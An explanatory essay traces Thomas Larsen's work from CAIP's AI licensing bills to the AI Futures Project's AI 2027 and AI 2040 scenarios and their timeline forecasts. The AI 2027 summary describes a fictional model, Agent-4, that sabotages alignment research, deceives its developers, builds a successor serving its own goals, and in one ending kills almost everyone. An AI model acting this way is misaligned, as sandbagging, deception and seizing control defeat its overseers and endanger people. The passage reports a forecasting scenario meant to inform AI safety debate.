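Under Green-Lowe, CAIP released its first complete bill, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), on 9 April 2024. The bill combined permits, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a new government office and emergency powers. It was model legislation, a draft for legislators to adopt or adapt. A LessWrong post about the release, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), quoted a report that the draft did not yet have any congressional sponsors.

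The bill sorted models into tiers by training compute. The first tier with any duties appears to have started at 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers needed a full licence from 10²⁶, about 33 times the "high risk" figure that 1a3orn had reported. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* applied the tiers to Llama 3.1, an open model that Meta had trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the bill, Meta would have had to register the model in advance and run basic benchmark tests, but would not have needed a full licence. In August 2023 CAIP had wanted the government to be able to refuse models only slightly better than Llama 2, so its critics had won much of what they asked for. Green-Lowe's staff still complained about how little Meta had disclosed about its training data.

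Licensing also faces a constitutional objection, which a higher threshold wouldn't resolve. In the August 2023 discussion, one commenter thought Congress could license AI under its power over interstate commerce, as it does with drugs and weapons. Another replied that this power doesn't allow prior restraint on speech, which means requiring the government's permission to publish. A critic at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the same objection to the 2024 bill. The strength of the objection depends on whether courts would treat training or releasing a model as speech. A chip registry would raise this problem much less than a ban on publishing weights without a licence.

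The second version, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), kept the same main parts but based permits on audits by independent private firms. The Center for AI Policy (2025) presented it as a way to reduce catastrophic risks while "ensuring continued innovation". Larsen had wanted a government agency to judge safety plans itself. With private auditors, the government would need fewer experts, but developers might shop around for a lenient auditor.

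Larsen can take some credit for the overall design of these bills. The launch announcement already proposed a federal authority with hardware monitoring, licensing, strict liability and emergency powers, and Larsen had promised tiers during the August dispute. But Green-Lowe was legislative director from the launch and wrote the bills, so even the early design was probably joint work. The private audits came later. The 10²⁶ figure became public only after Larsen handed over, and neither the September essay nor the October statement proposed a specific FLOP figure.

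### Licensing in 2026

Licensing lost its most prominent supporter in the industry, OpenAI. The company had openly argued for licences for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. By the time of the report, the federal government was worried about overregulation and was opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, published in June 2026, still gave the government a large part in frontier safety. Its central proposal was a compulsory evaluation before release by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the requirement would have force only if CAISI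 had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Larsen's agency would also have needed enough staff and tools, but a slow regulator delays the developer under a licensing rule, whereas under OpenAI's plan CAISI would lose its chance to test the model before release.

Larsen's proposal for emergency powers has fared better than the licensing proposal. In July, Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm (MINT Research, 2026). The Center for AI Policy had asked for a similar "stop button" when it started. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, to strengthen oversight of advanced AI.

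People still disagree about which systems such laws should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued for regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. In 2023, a commenter on CAIP's announcement had suggested a similar rule for any organisation with an AI compute budget above $100 million. Such a rule would cover a large company's models even if they were trained with under 10²⁶ FLOP, but it would miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous system. The Center for Data Innovation wants CAISI to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and to update the definition regularly. Larsen had also proposed a definition that could be changed, in September 2023, but his would have determined which systems needed a licence.

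## Forecasting at the AI Futures Project

After CAIP, Larsen joined the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that writes forecasts and detailed scenarios about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs it. Most of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. It is a 501(c)(3), so it can't lobby as freely as CAIP could.

The date Larsen joined the AI Futures Project doesn't seem to be public. An early version of its home page lists an article from October 2024 as published and AI 2027 as forthcoming, with Larsen as a co-author. Larsen was therefore working on the scenario before its release on 3 April 2025, possibly from the start of the project in summer 2024.

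*AI 2027* (2025) lists Larsen third of its five authors, after Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander and before Eli Lifland and the chip forecaster Romeo Dean. Alexander helped with the editing, according to Wikipedia's article *AI Futures Project*. The authors did not say who wrote which passages. The most specific credit for Larsen is on the early home page, which credits a forthcoming study called "AI Goals" to Larsen, Kokotajlo and Lifland. The study is about what future AI agents will want, a subject close to the question about the coin that Larsen had worked on in 2022.

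The project also runs tabletop exercises, or war games, for people from universities, technology companies and government. The authors used these in writing the endings. Larsen may well have helped run some, but Larsen's staff biography doesn't mention them, and only the managing director, Lauren Mangla, is listed as working on them now.

### How the authors wrote AI 2027

The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on trends, war games, comments from experts and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. They were not aiming for a particular ending. The first one they reached was a catastrophe, so they also wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

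Writing period by period makes it harder to skip awkward steps, such as how a company would react to a theft or who would have the authority to stop a project. But every added step makes the whole story less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The forecasters accepted that they were describing one of many possible futures, and offered prizes for the best alternatives.

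### What happens in the scenario

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains AI models mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026 the models make its algorithmic progress about 50% faster. In early 2027 China steals the weights of one of these models, and OpenBrain becomes even less willing to slow down. By March it has Agent-3, which programs better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Algorithmic progress is only about four times as fast as it would be without AI, because the copies share a limited number of chips for their experiments.

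The argument for the next steps in the scenario is that AI shortens the time needed to build better AI. Suppose human researchers on their own would need five years to get from a superhuman programmer to an AI that beats the best people at all AI research. If AI makes that research ten times as fast on average, the same work would take six months. In the scenario, OpenBrain has such a system, Agent-4, by September 2027.

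Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain's researchers notice that it does better on some alignment research when they add random noise to its calculations, which suggests that it has been quietly sabotaging the work. They also find signs of deception when they test its internals. A whistleblower leaks the findings, and the story divides when a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

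In the race ending, the committee keeps going because China is only months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. In November 2027, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 work together as "a near-perfect hive mind" and are better at office politics than any group of people, a description that Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* reproduces. Officials trust Agent-5 with more and more, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

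In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to restrict Agent-4. Researchers catch it lying, shut it down and build new models that reason in English so people can check their thinking. The US government gives OpenBrain its American rivals' computing power to preserve its lead. OpenBrain eventually builds an aligned superintelligence, and the United States makes a deal with China.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that even if alignment succeeds, power would by default end up with a few dozen technology executives and members of the executive branch. He thought they would be too divided to run a crushing dictatorship, but that "technofeudalism" would be a fair name for the result.

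### What the dates meant

The authors thought AGI was more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year, but more likely than not to arrive later, since the probabilities of the later years added up to more than half. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. Other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one. Larsen's own median was not given separately.

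Many readers took the title as a straightforward prediction anyway, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the website to correct this. A different title could have prevented some of the confusion. The authors also wrote that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation", so Larsen was not endorsing the slowdown ending as a plan.

### What carried over from 2023

In 2023, Larsen estimated a more than 20% chance of catastrophe-capable AI by 2030. AI 2027 is compatible with that estimate, but the figure was only a lower bound, so it is hard to tell whether Larsen's expectations had changed. AI 2027 more clearly reflects Larsen's earlier belief that alignment is probably hard. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team tries several techniques, but the company still ends up with a model that works against it.

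The government in AI 2027 has little of the foresight Larsen had wanted. Officials join the oversight committee only after the leak, when Agent-4 is already running, and no agency licenses AI as CAIP had proposed. AI 2027 predicts what governments would do, so this doesn't mean that Larsen had given up on licensing.

The slowdown ending is closer to the example Larsen gave in the debate with Wentworth, in which a company stops in time and uses its lead to work on alignment. But AI 2027 had five authors, and Kokotajlo had published a similar kind of scenario in 2021, so the resemblance is not evidence that Larsen supplied the idea.

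AI-driven research is the largest addition to the 2023 argument. At the rate of algorithmic progress Larsen assumed then, a developer that needs ten times the legal compute threshold today could get under it in about 2.5 years. If AI makes algorithmic progress four times as fast, as Agent-3 does, that would take seven to eight months, so even an agency that updated its definition of frontier AI every year could be too late.

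### titotal's criticism of the timelines model

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model behind the dates. One of the model's methods used time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters extended the trend until the horizon was long enough for AI to replace human programmers.

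They gave a lot of weight to the possibility that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, all the later ones together with it take

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = 10D

months. With a first doubling of five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at an hour or a second. titotal argued that this curve largely fixed the answer in advance and that the forecasters had little evidence for it.

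There is a reasonable case for some curve of this kind. An AI that could do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of its tasks, so at some point its horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially. But the date depends heavily on the details. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, the sum is 100 months rather than 50.

The forecasters agreed that a graph they had posted on Twitter did not accurately show the model's typical path to superhuman programmers in March 2027, and apologised. They dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth. They also accepted that their forecasts for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, didn't fit their time-horizon forecasts, and that they perhaps shouldn't have used RE-Bench in the model. They paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes.

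They kept the possibility of faster-than-exponential growth. A year later, though, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They said it was unclear what horizon would be enough to automate programming, and that disagreements about the curve could produce vastly different predictions. These points cover most of titotal's earlier criticism. The criticism weakens the rest of AI 2027 much less, since the story about Agent-4 could happen as easily in 2035 as in 2027.

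### The forecasts since then

The project's forecasts moved later and then earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of programming about three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

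By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had shortened their forecasts because coding agents were improving faster than they had expected (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo's median forecast for when programming would be automated moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts changed little in the August update.

The November update changed much more. METR, an independent evaluator, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The earlier finding that progress had been slower than in the scenario combined many different predictions about 2025, while the new figure covers only how much AI speeds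 up research at one company in late 2026, so the two don't contradict each other.

The November update says that all its authors now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development down. They define this as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than swap its AI for a team of the world's best. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

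Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their main model, adjusted to fit the 1.7-fold figure, gave a median of February 2027. Before the adjustment, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of that much AI-driven acceleration by November. They tried to work out why the model had missed but reached no firm conclusion. They were right to change their forecasts after a miss that large, but the miss is also a reason not to put much trust in the exact months. The methods are also less independent than they look, because several start from the same recent speed-up, and METR would not have been surprised if the true overall acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold.

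The November update has six authors. The first four are Lifland, Halstead, Kokotajlo and Dean, and it is unclear whether Larsen is one of the other two. Larsen is not in the AI Futures Project blog's bylines for the December 2025, April or August forecasts, so timelines don't seem to have been Larsen's main work there.

### Larsen's views on slowing down

Larsen discussed the reaction to AI 2027 in The Intelligence Horizon's interview *Thomas Larsen (AI 2027): We have to start preparing for AGI*. He argued that superintelligence was highly likely within our lifetimes and could plausibly arrive in the next few years, and he doubted that people would deal with misalignment and misuse in time.

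Larsen's largest work since *AI 2027* is *AI 2040*, a second scenario from the AI Futures Project, published on 9 July 2026 with Larsen as lead author. Unlike *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China agree on a verified deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and they use the time to solve alignment and spread power more widely. Change is still very fast by ordinary standards, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.

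Larsen's 2023 proposals had started with American regulation, but AI 2040 makes the agreement with China central to the plan. This partly answers Wentworth's worry about a race, provided each government can check what the other is doing. One reader doubted that politicians would reach such an agreement, saying parts of the scenario were too strange to persuade anyone new to the subject.

The next day, in *Plan A*, a post signed only by Larsen, Larsen (2026) admitted to "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy and asked other people to write competing scenarios. Larsen complained that most plans for advanced AI are too abstract for anyone to tell whether they contradict themselves, and that none had been worked through publicly in as much depth as AI 2040. This is a fair complaint about policy papers, including, to some extent, CAIP's early proposals, which left much of the detail to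 a future regulator. Larsen had not given up on domestic rules, and in August published "How to pace the US frontier" with four colleagues. They described it as a set of tentative proposals for regulating AI in the United States.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay a large training run by six weeks. Lifland (2026) published the project's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, on 1 December. He wrote as "we" throughout but signed it alone, without Larsen. Lifland wanted companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and the United States to then negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he wanted companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

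Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because its research would continue in the meantime. In 2023, Larsen had made the same objection to short pauses, but he did not estimate how little they would delay such capabilities.
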